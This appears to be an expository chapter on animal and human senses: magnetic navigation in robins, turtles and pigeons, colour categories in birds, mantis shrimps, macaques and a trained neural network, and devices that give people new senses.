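An animal can use Earth's magnetic field as a compass to find direction, or as a map to get information about where it is. With only a compass, an animal that ocean currents have carried off course could know which way is north but not which way is home.

Both can make use of *inclination*, the angle at which the Earth's magnetic field lines meet the ground. The lines are level at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. If the Earth's field were that of a simple bar magnet (a dipole), its horizontal part at magnetic latitude λ would be proportional to cos λ and its vertical part to 2 sin λ. Dividing the second by the first gives the inclination I:

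tan I = 2 tan λ

At latitude 30°, tan λ is 0.577, so tan I is 1.155 and the inclination is about 49°. At latitude 50°, tan λ is 1.192, so tan I is 2.384 and the inclination is about 67°. The two latitudes are about 2,200 kilometres apart, so an animal would have to notice a change of less than one degree to place itself within 100 kilometres.

Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko showed in 1972 that European robins navigate by the inclination of the magnetic field, which is the slope of the field lines relative to the ground. The birds ignore polarity, the difference between magnetic north and south that a hiker's compass needle responds to. They reversed their heading when the Wiltschkos reversed only the vertical part of the field, but kept it when the whole field was reversed, because the slope had not changed. This *inclination compass* distinguishes "towards the pole" from "towards the equator",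 and it fails at the magnetic equator, where the field lines are parallel to the ground.

A map needs more than inclination, because any one value of it occurs all the way round the globe. The second quantity is *intensity*, the strength of the field. For a dipole,

B = B₀ √(1 + 3 sin² λ)

where B₀ is the strength at the equator. With B₀ at 30 microtesla, the intensity is about 40 microtesla at latitude 30° and 50 at latitude 50°. But in a perfect dipole this would be no help, since inclination and intensity would both depend on latitude alone. The map works only because the real field is irregular. Lines of equal inclination and lines of equal intensity cross in many parts of the ocean, and where they do, the pair of values can mark a place. Intagliata, in *Loggerhead Turtles Sense Longitude, Too*, describes evidence that young loggerheads can tell east from west in the Atlantic by the magnetic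 field, although it varies much less in that direction than from north to south.

### Turtles that learn a magnetic address

Captive loggerhead turtles "dance" when they expect food, raising their heads out of the water, opening their mouths, flapping their flippers and sometimes spinning. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) describes how Kayla Goforth and colleagues (2025) used the dance to test whether a turtle can learn the magnetic signature of a place.

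The researchers put each young turtle in a bucket of seawater inside electric coils that could reproduce the magnetic field at a distant location. One comparison used fields from the Gulf of Mexico and near New Hampshire, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Dancing Baby Sea Turtles Help Researchers Unravel the Mysteries of Their Navigational Superpowers*. For two months the turtles spent equal time in both fields but got food in only one. When the researchers then switched between the fields without giving food, the turtles danced more in the one where they had eaten. IFLScience's *Watch Turtles Boogie When Magnetic Fields Say Food Is Near* reported that the turtles still did so four months after training ended, and that one group later learned a second pair of fields.

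The turtles never left the laboratory, so the water, smells and light were the same in both conditions. Because a dance has no heading, the test measures the map sense without the compass. When the team added radio-frequency fields, the turtles still recognised the magnetic signature, but similar fields disoriented turtles in a separate test of orientation. Scientific American's *The Surprising Importance of This Adorable Sea Turtle Dance* reports the team's conclusion that turtles have two magnetic senses, one for direction and one for the features that mark a place.

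It is less clear how much turtles depend on the map at sea. Benhamou, Sudre and colleagues (2011) note in *The Role of Geomagnetic Cues in Green Turtle Open Sea Navigation* that green turtles with a strong magnet on the head had trouble returning to their nesting site from 100 kilometres away. Yet turtles with disturbed magnetic senses have migrated more than 2,000 kilometres as successfully as untreated ones, presumably by using other cues.

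### Three possible mechanisms

Behaviour shows that many animals detect the Earth's magnetic field, but nobody has identified the receptor with certainty in any of them. Magnetic fields pass through tissue, so the receptor could be anywhere in the body. Researchers mostly consider three mechanisms. Different animals may use different ones, and a single animal may use more than one.

**Radical pairs.** Light strikes a cryptochrome, a protein found in the eye, and makes an electron jump from one part of a molecular pair to the other. Each part now has an unpaired electron. The Earth's field affects how the two electrons' spins change relative to each other, and the spins affect which chemical products form. The chemistry would therefore vary with the protein's angle to the field. Reversing the field's polarity would make no difference, which fits the robin's inclination compass. Robins also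 need blue or green light to use this compass, which fits a mechanism that starts with light. Radio-frequency fields should disturb the spins, and they do disrupt the turtle's compass.

This evidence is indirect, and attempts to find the nerve cells involved have had mixed results. An earlier study reported magnetically sensitive cells in the pigeon's optic tectum, a visual area of the brain. *Extracellular recordings reveal absence of magneto sensitive units in the avian optic tectum* reports finding essentially no such cells at 91 sites in 24 pigeons, whether in darkness or in red, green or blue light.

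Tiny crystals of **magnetite**, an iron mineral, could turn like compass needles and pull on a receptor. A strong magnetic pulse can remagnetise these crystals but should not affect radical pairs. In *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse*, Mackiewicz, Glazener and colleagues (2025) trained 16 loggerheads by Goforth's method and then gave them a five-millisecond pulse. The next day, the turtles danced less in the field they associated with food. Placing them in the device without a pulse did not have this effect.

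The team gave every turtle the pulse last in case its effects lingered. Repeated testing might therefore explain part of the decline, although the team kept up the training throughout. Magnetic pulses also alter the activity of many genes in fish and lobsters, including some with no obvious connection to iron.

*Magnetoreception in birds* reviews evidence that the trigeminal nerve carries information about magnetic intensity. Migrants normally correct their course when researchers move them or simulate the magnetic field of another region, but birds whose trigeminal nerve had been cut did not. Together with the turtle results, this makes magnetite the leading candidate for the sensor behind the map.

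*Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles* (Lim, Goforth and colleagues, 2026) tried to narrow down where the receptors are. Turtles danced less with a weak magnet on the head, but not with the same magnet on the shell. The magnet's field faded to almost nothing within three centimetres, so the obvious explanation is that the receptors are in the head. But the study used only 15 turtles, and the direct comparison between head and shell was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real difference.

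**Induction.** A conductor that moves through a magnetic field develops a voltage. A shark that swims at one metre per second across a field of 50 microtesla could experience an electric field of up to 500 nanovolts per centimetre. Marine animals with electroreceptors can detect as little as 5 nanovolts per centimetre, according to *Magnetoreception—A sense without a receptor*, so the signal looks large enough to detect. Scientists long dismissed induction in land animals because air does not conduct. *Myths in magnetosensation* proposes that the circuit could be inside the body, in the fluid-filled semicircular canals of the inner ear, which register rotation of the head.

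The best evidence for this comes from pigeons. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (late 2025), Gregory Nordmann, Spencer Balay and colleagues exposed pigeons to magnetic stimuli, made their brains transparent and mapped active neurons throughout, without choosing a region in advance. Activity rose in the medial vestibular nuclei, which receive signals from the inner ear, and in part of the forebrain called the caudal mesopallium. It rose even in darkness, which a light-dependent mechanism cannot easily explain. The team also found hair cells in the semicircular canals with the molecular equipment to detect weak electric currents.

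The study identifies a probable pathway, but it does not show that pigeons use it to find their way home. According to LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear*, its senior author, David Keays, thinks a "dark compass" in the inner ear may exist alongside a light-dependent one in the visual system, and that magnetic senses have probably evolved several times. The turtle results don't settle whether turtles use induction. A magnet that stays fixed to the head should not disturb an induction sensor, but Lim and colleagues could not rule out that theirs wobbled by a millimetre or two.

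### A possible response in people

Humans may also respond to the Earth's field without knowing it. In *Transduction of the Geomagnetic Field as Evidenced from alpha-Band Activity in the Human Brain*, Wang, Hilburn and colleagues (2019) recorded brain waves while coils rotated an Earth-strength field around each participant. Some rotations reduced the alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second that usually weakens when the brain processes a stimulus. It dropped most, by about 25%, when a north-pointing field swung anticlockwise, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some People's Brains Can Sense Earth's Magnetic Field*. Four participants gave the same results weeks later.

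The response depended on the field's polarity, which a radical-pair compass could not detect, so the researchers suspect magnetite. Peter Hore, an Oxford chemist who studies bird navigation, found the result plausible but said it needed replication. No independent laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment since. *Delayed Correlations Between Geomagnetic Activity and Human EEG Alpha and Theta Oscillations* links brain waves to magnetic disturbances about 19 days earlier, but it does not test the earlier experiment's claim.

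Even if the finding holds up, it would show only the weakest kind of access to the magnetic field, like skin reddening in ultraviolet light. The participants were not aware of the field, and nothing suggests that their brains used the signal, so human magnetoreception is a poor guide to what a turtle can do. People who want to use magnetic north have to wear a device that turns it into something they can feel.

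### Old objects by new routes

The fish and the turtles clearly have access to information that people cannot sense, but it is more doubtful that they have new categories, because most of what they do with these senses concerns objects, places and directions that people also recognise. *Information Is Where You Find It* treats the electric field as another medium that, like light, carries information about an animal's surroundings. The transfer experiments support this view. A fish that learns to recognise a cuboid with its electric sense can then pick it out by sight, so what it learned is not specific to the electric sense.

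But those experiments tested shape, which both senses can detect. Electric colour is a better candidate for a new category because it can't be seen. Its groupings make sense for a predator of midge larvae, while a person sorting the same items by eye would never put a capacitor with the larvae. However, entomologists already separate chironomids from other larvae, and Gottwald and colleagues could state the fish's rule as a ratio of two measurements. As with the bat's acoustic mirror, the sense changes which things count as food, but "food" itself remains a familiar category.

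The turtle's idea of a place may be stranger, because "home" may be wherever the right combination of magnetic inclination and intensity occurs, rather than a fixed stretch of sand. The Earth's field drifts over the years, so a turtle that identifies its beach this way should look for it a little further along the coast as time passes. Loggerheads appear to do this. In the largest sea turtle rookery in North America, the distribution of nests over 19 years changed along with small changes in the field. Turtles in a North Carolina laboratory likewise danced in response to the magnetic field of a location in the Gulf of Mexico.

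A robin also divides up directions differently from us. North in Norway and south in New Zealand are opposite directions on a hiker's compass, but the robin's inclination compass gives the same reading for both because both lead towards a pole. People can easily express this concept, since meteorologists already describe winds and storms as moving "poleward".

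## Colour categories in animals with other photoreceptors

People and many animals share colour vision, which makes it easier to compare across species than an electric or magnetic sense. Researchers can measure which wavelengths each receptor in an eye absorbs, calculate which lights that eye could tell apart, and then test the animal. Most birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, which seems to add colours, and some mantis shrimps have twelve types. But an animal's receptors are a poor guide to where it draws the line between one colour and the next, so having more types than people do doesn't necessarily mean that it sorts colours into groups that people don't have.

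### From a spectrum to a few numbers

A light's spectrum is the amount of light it contains at each wavelength. A photoreceptor absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but every photon it absorbs has the same effect, whatever its wavelength. The receptor therefore reduces the whole spectrum to one number, its *quantum catch*:

q = Σ S(λ) × L(λ)

Here L(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, S(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity at that wavelength, and the sum covers all wavelengths. The human eye has three types of cone, the receptors used for colour, so it reduces any spectrum to three numbers. Two different lights that produce the same three numbers look identical, and vision scientists call them *metamers*. *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) traces this account to James Clerk Maxwell, who showed in the nineteenth century that people match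 colours by equating the light absorbed in each type of receptor.

The following example uses invented sensitivities to three pure lights:

| Receptor | Green light | Yellow light | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-wave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Long-wave | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Extra | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Light A is 100 units of yellow. Light B is 50 units of green and 100 of red. The middle-wave receptor catches 50 from A and 40 + 10 = 50 from B. The long-wave receptor catches 80 from A and 30 + 50 = 80 from B. An animal with only these two receptors cannot tell the lights apart, and adding a short-wave receptor that doesn't respond to yellow, green or red would not help. But the extra receptor catches 90 from A and only 30 from B, so an animal that has it could easily distinguish them.

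Metamers are very common. A spectrum measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 consists of 31 numbers. With three receptor types, there are 28 independent ways to change those numbers without changing how many photons any type absorbs, as long as no number falls below zero. With four types, there are still 27.

The number of receptor types also limits how many dimensions colour can have. Brightness takes up one dimension, so three types leave two for hue and saturation, and four types leave three. An animal's colour vision may have fewer dimensions than its receptors allow, because its nervous system also has to compare their outputs.

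### Hummingbirds and colours outside the rainbow

People see purple when light stimulates the blue-sensitive and red-sensitive cones but hardly affects the green-sensitive cones between them. No single wavelength can do this, so purple is not in the rainbow. Such colours are called *non-spectral*, and purple is the only one humans see. Birds have a fourth type of cone, which responds to ultraviolet or violet light, so in theory they see five non-spectral colours: purple, ultraviolet+red, ultraviolet+green, ultraviolet+yellow and ultraviolet+purple.

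In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) tested whether wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado can see these colours. They built two tubes, each with four LEDs that could mix ultraviolet, blue, green and red light. One tube stood beside a saucer of sugar water and the other beside plain water, and an observer noted which one each bird visited first. The team regularly swapped the positions so that the birds could not learn where the sugar was. Over three summers they ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits.

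A statistical model estimated how often birds that had learned the task chose the rewarded colour. The average was 0.83 in the non-spectral experiments, compared with 0.79 for red against green and 0.58 when both tubes showed the same colour. Guessing would give 0.5, but the model assumed birds could do no worse than guess, which probably raised the 0.58 estimate a little.

Birds could also tell a mixture of 33% ultraviolet and 44% green from one of 59% ultraviolet and 27% green. The researchers calculated that both mixtures stimulated the green-sensitive cone about equally, and they doubt that these birds distinguish ultraviolet lights by brightness alone. The birds therefore probably compare signals from their ultraviolet-sensitive and green-sensitive cones. Proving that they have four-dimensional colour vision would require a colour-mixing test showing that four primary lights, and no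 fewer, are enough to match any colour a bird can see.

This is good evidence of new access, because people cannot see the ultraviolet in these mixtures. Stoddard and colleagues say that people cannot imagine many of a bird's colours. Their claim is about experience, like Nagel's point about bats, and it doesn't make the colours untranslatable, because the researchers could specify each one by setting four LEDs. The experiments tested only whether birds can tell two colours apart, not whether a hummingbird treats all mixtures of ultraviolet and green as one kind of colour.

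### Twelve channels in mantis shrimps

Some mantis shrimps, which are marine crustaceans, have twelve types of colour receptor, so biologists wondered whether they see colour in twelve dimensions. In *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014), Hanne Thoen and three colleagues found that the animals needed two wavelengths to differ by 15 to 25 nanometres to tell them apart. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gives the required difference as 1 to 8 nanometres for people and 5 to 20 for honeybees.

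Each of a mantis shrimp's colour receptors covers a narrow band of wavelengths. Thoen's team proposed that the animal may recognise a colour directly from the pattern of active receptors, or perhaps just from the most active one, without finely comparing their signals. This *binning* would be quick and need little processing in the brain, but the animal would miss fine distinctions between colours.

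Wang and Marshall found that binning cannot be the whole explanation. They trained mantis shrimps to take food from a coloured cable tie and ignore two grey ones, then covered the tank with a coloured filter. Under green light, a green tie and a grey tie both reflect mostly green light, so they should stimulate much the same channels, and an animal that relied only on binning should confuse them. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Animals trained on green chose correctly 76% of the time under green light, and those trained on red 74% under red light. Animals trained on blue chose correctly 40% of the time under blue light, which was not significantly better than guessing. The sample was small, because only 20 of the 69 animals that entered training performed reliably enough to be included.

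The researchers concluded that mantis shrimps combine binning with some comparison between receptors. If mantis shrimps rely mainly on binning, the receptors themselves may sort light into about a dozen kinds, which would be the most direct way for an eye to create categories. Poor colour discrimination doesn't establish that the receptors do this, however, because an animal can fail to tell similar colours apart without grouping them.

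### Telling colours apart and grouping them

A person can tell navy from sky blue and still call both blue. Discrimination is the ability to tell colours apart, while categorisation is treating colours as the same kind, even when one can tell them apart. In *categorical perception*, two colours from different categories are easier to tell apart than two equally different colours from the same category.

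The best evidence for this in birds comes from zebra finches. Males have beaks that range from light orange to dark red, and females prefer red. Caves, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, chose eight colours across this range, spaced about equally for a finch's eye. Females learned to find seeds under discs whose halves were different colours and to ignore discs of a single colour. In each test, a bird saw six discs, two of which had two colours. She passed if she flipped those two first, which would happen by chance one time in fifteen.

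The 26 birds were 31% more likely to pass with colours 1 and 6 than with colours 1 and 5, which suggested a boundary between 5 and 6. The team then tested pairs two steps apart along the whole range. Birds passed 26 percentage points more often when the two colours were on opposite sides of the boundary. This improvement was about as large as that from moving the colours three steps further apart within a category.

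The colours also differed in brightness, as real beaks do, so the researchers ran a test with matching shades of grey. Birds did better with the grey pairs that had more contrast. The researchers concluded that brightness may help form the categories but cannot fully explain them.

In 2001 Jones, Osorio and Baddeley trained chicks to associate two colours with food, such as red and a greenish yellow, and then tested them on colours they had never seen. The chicks preferred the orange in between, but did not extend the rule to colours beyond the two they had learned. They also generalised from red and blue to purple, but not from yellow and blue to the grey between them. The chicks had apparently learned a range of colours and not just two examples, though the experimenters chose the ends of that range.

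### Monkeys with human cones

Macaques have almost the same cones as people, so if cones alone determined colour categories, macaques should have the same categories as us. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested four macaques. A monkey saw a coloured disc, waited less than a second, and then looked at one of four options. It got a reward only for choosing the exact match. The four monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 colours from all round the colour circle.

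The researchers were interested in the mistakes because a colour category should attract wrong answers towards its centre. People who misremember a yellowish green, for example, tend to choose a more typical green. English speakers' mistakes in such tests reveal four centres. The monkeys' mistakes seemed to reveal two, a peach and a teal.

But unevenly spaced colours could have the same effect. If the monkeys see the colours on one side of the target as closer together, that side has more near matches, and their average mistake will lean that way. If the cause is a category, a monkey should mistake an outlying colour for a central one more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing should make both mistakes equally common. The monkeys' mistakes fitted uneven spacing better, although one monkey seemed to have a category of its own.

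Garside and colleagues concluded that people need something like language to arrive at shared colour categories. Davidoff and Fagot (2010) had argued in an earlier review that colour categories are at least partly linguistic. Related experiments found a boundary between blue and green in people but not in baboons.

A newer experiment suggests that language may not be necessary for colour categories. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) spent nine years teaching two macaques the colours of twelve shapes, which came in a lighter and a darker version of six hues. In a later matching test without the shapes, each monkey's mistakes leaned towards four to six colours, compared with two in untrained monkeys. The trained monkeys may have formed categories because the colours mattered to them. However, the team could not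 rule out uneven spacing this time, and the colours that the mistakes leaned towards differed somewhat between the two monkeys.

### Predicting focal colours from surfaces

*Focal colours* are the shades people pick as the best examples of a colour word, such as the reddest red. Speakers of many unrelated languages pick similar shades. In *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, Philipona and O'Regan (2006) tried to derive these shades from how surfaces change the light that falls on them.

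The calculation takes one surface at a time. For a given light, let u be the three cone catches from the light itself, and v the three catches from the light that the surface reflects. After computing u and v for many natural lights, one looks for a single 3 × 3 matrix A that fits them all:

v ≈ A u

An exact matrix need not exist, because two metameric lights have the same u, but a surface can reflect them differently and so produce two values of v. The approximation still works very well because natural lights and surfaces vary smoothly enough across the spectrum.

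The next step is to find the eigenvectors of A, the combinations of cone catches that the surface only scales up or down. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues, r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃. For most surfaces, all three are moderate. A surface is *singular* if one or two are close to zero. Its reflected light then varies in only two dimensions, or one, however much the incoming light varies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eigenvalues r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.04 for a red surface, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.05 for a yellow one, and 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 for a brown one. The ratio r₁/r₂ is 12 for red and 1.6 for brown, and r₂/r₃ is 12 for yellow and about 1.7 for brown. Philipona and O'Regan calculated a singularity index by dividing each ratio by its maximum across all surfaces and keeping the higher result. If 12 is the maximum for both ratios, red and yellow score 1 and brown scores about 0.14.

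They applied this calculation to the standard coloured chips that the World Color Survey had shown to speakers of 110 languages. The most singular chips were close to those that speakers most often chose as the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue, even though the calculation uses no data about language or the brain.

The philosophers Johnson and Wright argued in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan* that it was unclear what the mathematics implied about real colour vision and that the singularity index was faulty. They also pointed out that the comparison with the survey lacked a quantitative test. Philipona and O'Regan answered in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the work and some elementary mathematics.

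In later calculations, the match with human focal colours held up for many kinds of light and a wide range of receptors, including some quite unlike human cones, but it depended heavily on which surfaces were included. The method may therefore reveal more about the pigments in the chips than about the human eye.

To apply the method to another species, a researcher would need the sensitivity of each receptor, the spectra of the lights in its habitat, and the reflectance of surfaces that matter to it, including in the ultraviolet. For a bird with four cones, A becomes a 4 × 4 matrix with four eigenvalues and three ratios. Researchers have measured cone sensitivities in only a few bird species, according to *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance*. Reflectance data are less scarce. Stoddard and colleagues analysed 965 plumage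 spectra and 2,350 plant spectra, and estimated that about a third of these colours are non-spectral to a hummingbird.

Checking the answer would be the hardest part, because a bird cannot point to the best example of red. The zebra finch may be the best species to start with, since researchers have estimated its cone sensitivities and know where one of its colour category boundaries lies, between colours 5 and 6. The method would pass a first test if it predicted a singular surface on each side of that boundary.

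Macaques are a problem for the idea that singularities are enough to create colour categories. Their cones are nearly the same as ours, so the calculation should predict nearly the same focal colours, yet Garside's monkeys did not share any categories. Singular surfaces might still be easy to build a category around once an animal has a reason to form one.

### Categories in a network trained on photographs

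de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, looked for colour categories in a system with no language and no body. They used ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and adapted a method from a 1971 experiment on pigeons. The pigeons had learned to match colours to a few samples, and the points at which they switched from one sample to another stayed much the same when the samples changed.

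The team kept the network's weights fixed and replaced only its last layer, which they trained to sort images of coloured words into between four and nine narrow bands of hue. They tested it on every hue, then repeated the process with the bands shifted slightly. Most of the borders between the network's output categories stayed roughly in place, whereas they should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. The team counted about seven of these stable borders. Ten people who did a similar task had borders in similar places, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green.

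The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. That network had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hues as people do. Since the images were the same, the difference must come from the task. The colours in the photographs probably matter too, because the researchers found that clustering those colours efficiently could explain part of the result.

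This experiment shows that a network can develop human-like colour categories without training on colour names. It is weaker evidence about non-human vision, because the photographs came from cameras that imitate the three human cones, and people chose the object labels. The result may not apply to a network trained on images with many more wavelength bands.

Later work from the same laboratory complicates the comparison with people. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) had twenty people strike flying cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better. When the researchers shifted the range of hues towards blue or green, the border between the two colours moved part of the way in the same direction. The same happened between pink and purple, and even with hues that had no category border between them. The borders people show in a matching task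 therefore depend partly on which colours the experimenter offers.

### What puts a boundary where it is

An animal's receptors limit which colours it can put in different categories, because it cannot tell metamers apart. Within that limit, receptors seem to determine little about the categories, since people and macaques have nearly the same cones but categorise colours differently. The same may be true of zebra finches. Caves and colleagues examined data from pigeon eyes, in place of finch eyes, and thought photoreceptor sensitivity alone probably did not explain the finches' category boundary.

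Signalling is a plausible cause of categorical colour perception in zebra finches, because females judge males by beak colour. To test this, Caves and colleagues, in *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches* (2021), gave the orange-to-red test to Bengalese finches, relatives whose plumage is black, brown and white. These birds had no category boundary in that range and told colours apart by how much they differed in hue and brightness.

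This supports the signalling explanation, but it compares only two species, which also differ in other ways. *Categorical Perception of Color Along a Blue-Green Continuum in Female Zebra Finches*, from the same group, reports that zebra finches also have a boundary between blue and green, colours that male beaks never have. That boundary was less sharp than the one between orange and red, so signalling may strengthen a tendency to categorise that the birds have anyway.

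The strongest evidence suggests that colour categories depend on the task, meaning what the animal or network has to use colour for. The two networks used the same architecture and images and differed only in the task they had learned. The results from the trained macaques also support this explanation, though less strongly. The finches fit it too, since mate choice is a task. This suggests that for a model trained on data from an unfamiliar instrument, the training objective may be a better guide to the model's categories than the instrument is.

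None of these boundaries marks a new category. The zebra finch's boundary lies in a range that English also divides, into orange and red, and the researchers located it to within one step on a row of coloured papers. A new category is more likely among colours that only animals with a fourth type of cone can tell apart. Researchers could look for one by giving hummingbirds the finches' test, using a series of lights from pure green to pure ultraviolet.

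## People and animals given new senses

When researchers give an adult person or animal a new source of information, they can compare the same individual before and after, and they can ask a person what it is like. A hummingbird hatches with its fourth type of cone, so they can't compare how the same bird sorts colours before and after getting one.

*Sensory substitution* provides a familiar kind of information through a different sense, for example by letting a blind person feel a camera's picture on the skin. *Sensory augmentation* provides information that the body never had, such as the direction of magnetic north.

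Anyone who learns to use such a device can at least interpret its signal, as a driver reads a fuel gauge. They may also have gained a new perceptual quality, so that north directly feels like something, as red or loudness does. Or they may have gained a new concept, a way of grouping things that they can use for more than one purpose. A person could use the device well in any of these cases, so telling them apart requires other tests.

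### Pictures on the skin

*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes a device that turned a television picture into a pattern of touch. The team, which included the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, put 400 small vibrators in the back of a dental chair, in a 20-by-20 grid. Each one vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. The person in the chair aimed the camera by turning two wheels on its tripod. Thirty blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people tried the device.

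Seven people blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair. They learned to identify about 25 things, including a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take them 15 minutes to recognise, but by its fifth appearance they often needed no more than ten seconds. They could also describe the layout of objects on a table, even when one object partly hid another.

Users felt something on their backs when the camera was fixed, but described objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the picture.

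Controlling the camera also helped people tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, they still scored close to chance after 60 trials. Feedback alone raised their score to 60% after 54 trials. With feedback and control of the camera, they reached 100% within 54 trials and answered in a second or less. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a sensation to a stable outside world only if it changes in step with their own movements.

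They also corrected their first impression that users could recognise little or nothing with a fixed camera. Experienced blind users could quickly tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones without moving the camera. But they always moved it to judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was nearer, and were right 83% of the time. Sighted people who looked at the same coarse pattern on a screen were right 97% of the time. Controlling the camera seems to matter most for beginners and for judging depth.

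The philosopher Robert Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, offers another explanation. People who steer the camera know where it is pointing. Cues in the picture, such as the height and size of things, indicate where those things are relative to the camera, but users need to know where the camera is to work out where things are relative to their own bodies. Without that knowledge, the brain has no basis for changing its usual interpretation of a buzz on the back, which is that something is touching it.

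This explanation could be tested by having someone else move the camera while the user always knows where it points. Briscoe's account implies that the user could learn to locate objects under these conditions. If users still felt only the stimulation on their backs, that would favour sensorimotor theory, which ties perception to a practical grasp of how one's own movements change what one senses.

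Neither explanation settles what the experience is like. Briscoe lists five possibilities: touch that reaches further, a partial return of sight, a new sense, mental images, and quick inferences from touch. In a study he cites, people trained for a week with a device that stimulates the tongue. When researchers then applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex, four blind people felt tingling on the tongue, while blindfolded sighted people saw flashes of light. For those four, at least part of the experience seems to have remained touch.

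The device gave blind people new access to distant objects, but probably few new concepts. One user, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it comes closer. He already understood this relationship, but perceiving it for the first time in the chair was a revelation.

### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt has a ring of 30 vibrating elements and a compass, and it vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and practised outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Five others did the same amount of navigation practice without a belt.

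The researchers tested navigation by having people walk along a winding route while remembering numbers, then find their way back to the start. The belt made no significant difference before or after training, but with only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In an earlier analysis of the same training, eight of the nine belt wearers described a new sense of space, but the control group did not. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one wearer wrote in the sixth week. Wearers' ratings of their spatial perception rose by about 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, while the control group's stayed flat. But the wearers knew what the belt was for, and nobody wore a dummy belt, so expectation may explain part of the change.

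The questionnaires don't show clearly whether the vibration turned into a feeling of direction. One combined score rose over the weeks, but it included both a statement that the signal felt like vibration and one that it felt like something else. Ratings of conscious attention to the belt also rose, although some wearers wrote that they had begun to use it without noticing.

Recordings of sleep and brain activity suggest that the wearers were learning a skill. For example, they had more rapid-eye-movement sleep on the first night of training, an increase that earlier research had linked to learning skills. People who were only getting better at interpreting a signal might show the same increase.

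A larger study, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023), found better navigation in people who had trained with the belt. Twenty-seven people trained with it for six weeks, and then they and 26 controls explored a virtual city for two and a half hours. The researchers thought the earlier walking test might have been too small in scale, since people can track a route of about 20 metres by their sense of balance.

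In the virtual city, the belt group's median error in pointing to buildings was about 10 degrees smaller than the control group's, and their median time to walk to a building was 44 seconds shorter. Most of the differences were small by the usual statistical standards. The statistical tests also treated thousands of trials from 53 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

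The belt was on during these tasks, so the results may show only that it helps to have a compass. A control group with an ordinary compass would have addressed this. The only task with the belt off was pointing north, and the belt group's median error was about 80 degrees smaller than the controls'. But nobody had told the controls which way north was, so that comparison isn't very informative.

In the earlier group of nine, some wearers came to treat alignment with north, south, east or west as a property of objects. This is the best candidate for a new concept. It may have been a new way for them to group streets and buildings, but it wasn't new to people in general, since surveyors routinely record which way a building faces.

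### Testing for automatic use

Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?* that perception is always automatic. People can't decide, for example, to hear a sound on the left as if it came from the right. So someone who has to work out where north is from a device hasn't gained a feeling of north. But using the device automatically doesn't prove that someone has gained one, because skilled readers also recognise words automatically, without having gained a new sense.

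The team built the NaviEar, a compass worn on the head with headphones that play a bubbling sound. When the wearer faces north, the sound is at full volume in both ears. As they turn from north to east, it fades in the right ear, and as they turn from east to south, it fades in the left ear too. Ten people, including one of the researchers, trained with it for about five days while going about their lives in Paris. They became faster at all four training tasks the team measured and more accurate at three.

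Four tests of automatic use produced much weaker results:

- **Spotting a fault.** People walked along a path while the sound sometimes changed too slowly and then too quickly, or the reverse. They judged correctly whether this had happened 55% of the time before training and 62% after, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers would have expected about 90% from a real feeling of north.
- **Changing the code.** The team rotated the signal by a quarter turn, which should confuse anyone who responds to it automatically. After training, people responded significantly more slowly in one of two tasks, but did not make significantly more errors in either.
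- **Walking straight.** Blindfolded people veered less with the device on. But this benefit was there before training and did not grow.
- **Ignoring a false signal.** People walked simple routes blindfolded while the device exaggerated or understated their turns. The researchers had told them to ignore it, and it did not pull them off course.

The false signal is the most informative of these tests, because people can ignore a fuel gauge they know is broken but can't ignore a feeling of dizziness. The participants could apparently ignore the NaviEar, but half of them reported aftereffects when they took it off, such as still hearing the bubbles or being immediately aware of the compass directions. The study had only ten participants and about five days of training, so it doesn't rule out that a feeling of north develops later.

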